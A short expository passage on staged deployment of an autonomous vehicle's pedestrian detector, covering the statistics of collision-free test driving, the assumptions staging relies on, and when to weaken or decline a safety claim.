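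In a staged deployment, a company exposes few people to the product at first and uses their experience to decide on the next stage. Early stages are better for finding new conditions than for proving safety. Ten vehicles that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year would cover 125,000 kilometres in three months. If they had no collisions, the team could be 95% confident only that collisions are at least 42,000 kilometres apart on average, about 1% of the distance in the criterion. But the same drive could reveal dozens of new types of event. A company that uses staging also assumes that people will notice failures, that the first failure will be tolerable and that it can withdraw the product. It cannot withdraw model parameters once it has published them.

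When none of this is enough, the developers can stop claiming that the pedestrian detector is acceptably safe as the vehicle's means of noticing pedestrians, and could instead offer it as an extra warning for an attentive driver. This weaker claim needs its own evidence, particularly evidence that drivers do not start to rely on the warning.

For the pedestrian detector, it is most defensible to restrict the route and speed first and then release in stages, since those limits reduce the harm from an unexpected failure early in the release. Declining to make the claim is better where a single failure would be intolerable or the release irreversible, because the team would learn of its mistake too late to correct it. This is also the most expensive choice, because the company cannot release the vehicle for driverless use if the case for driverless operation depends on that claim.
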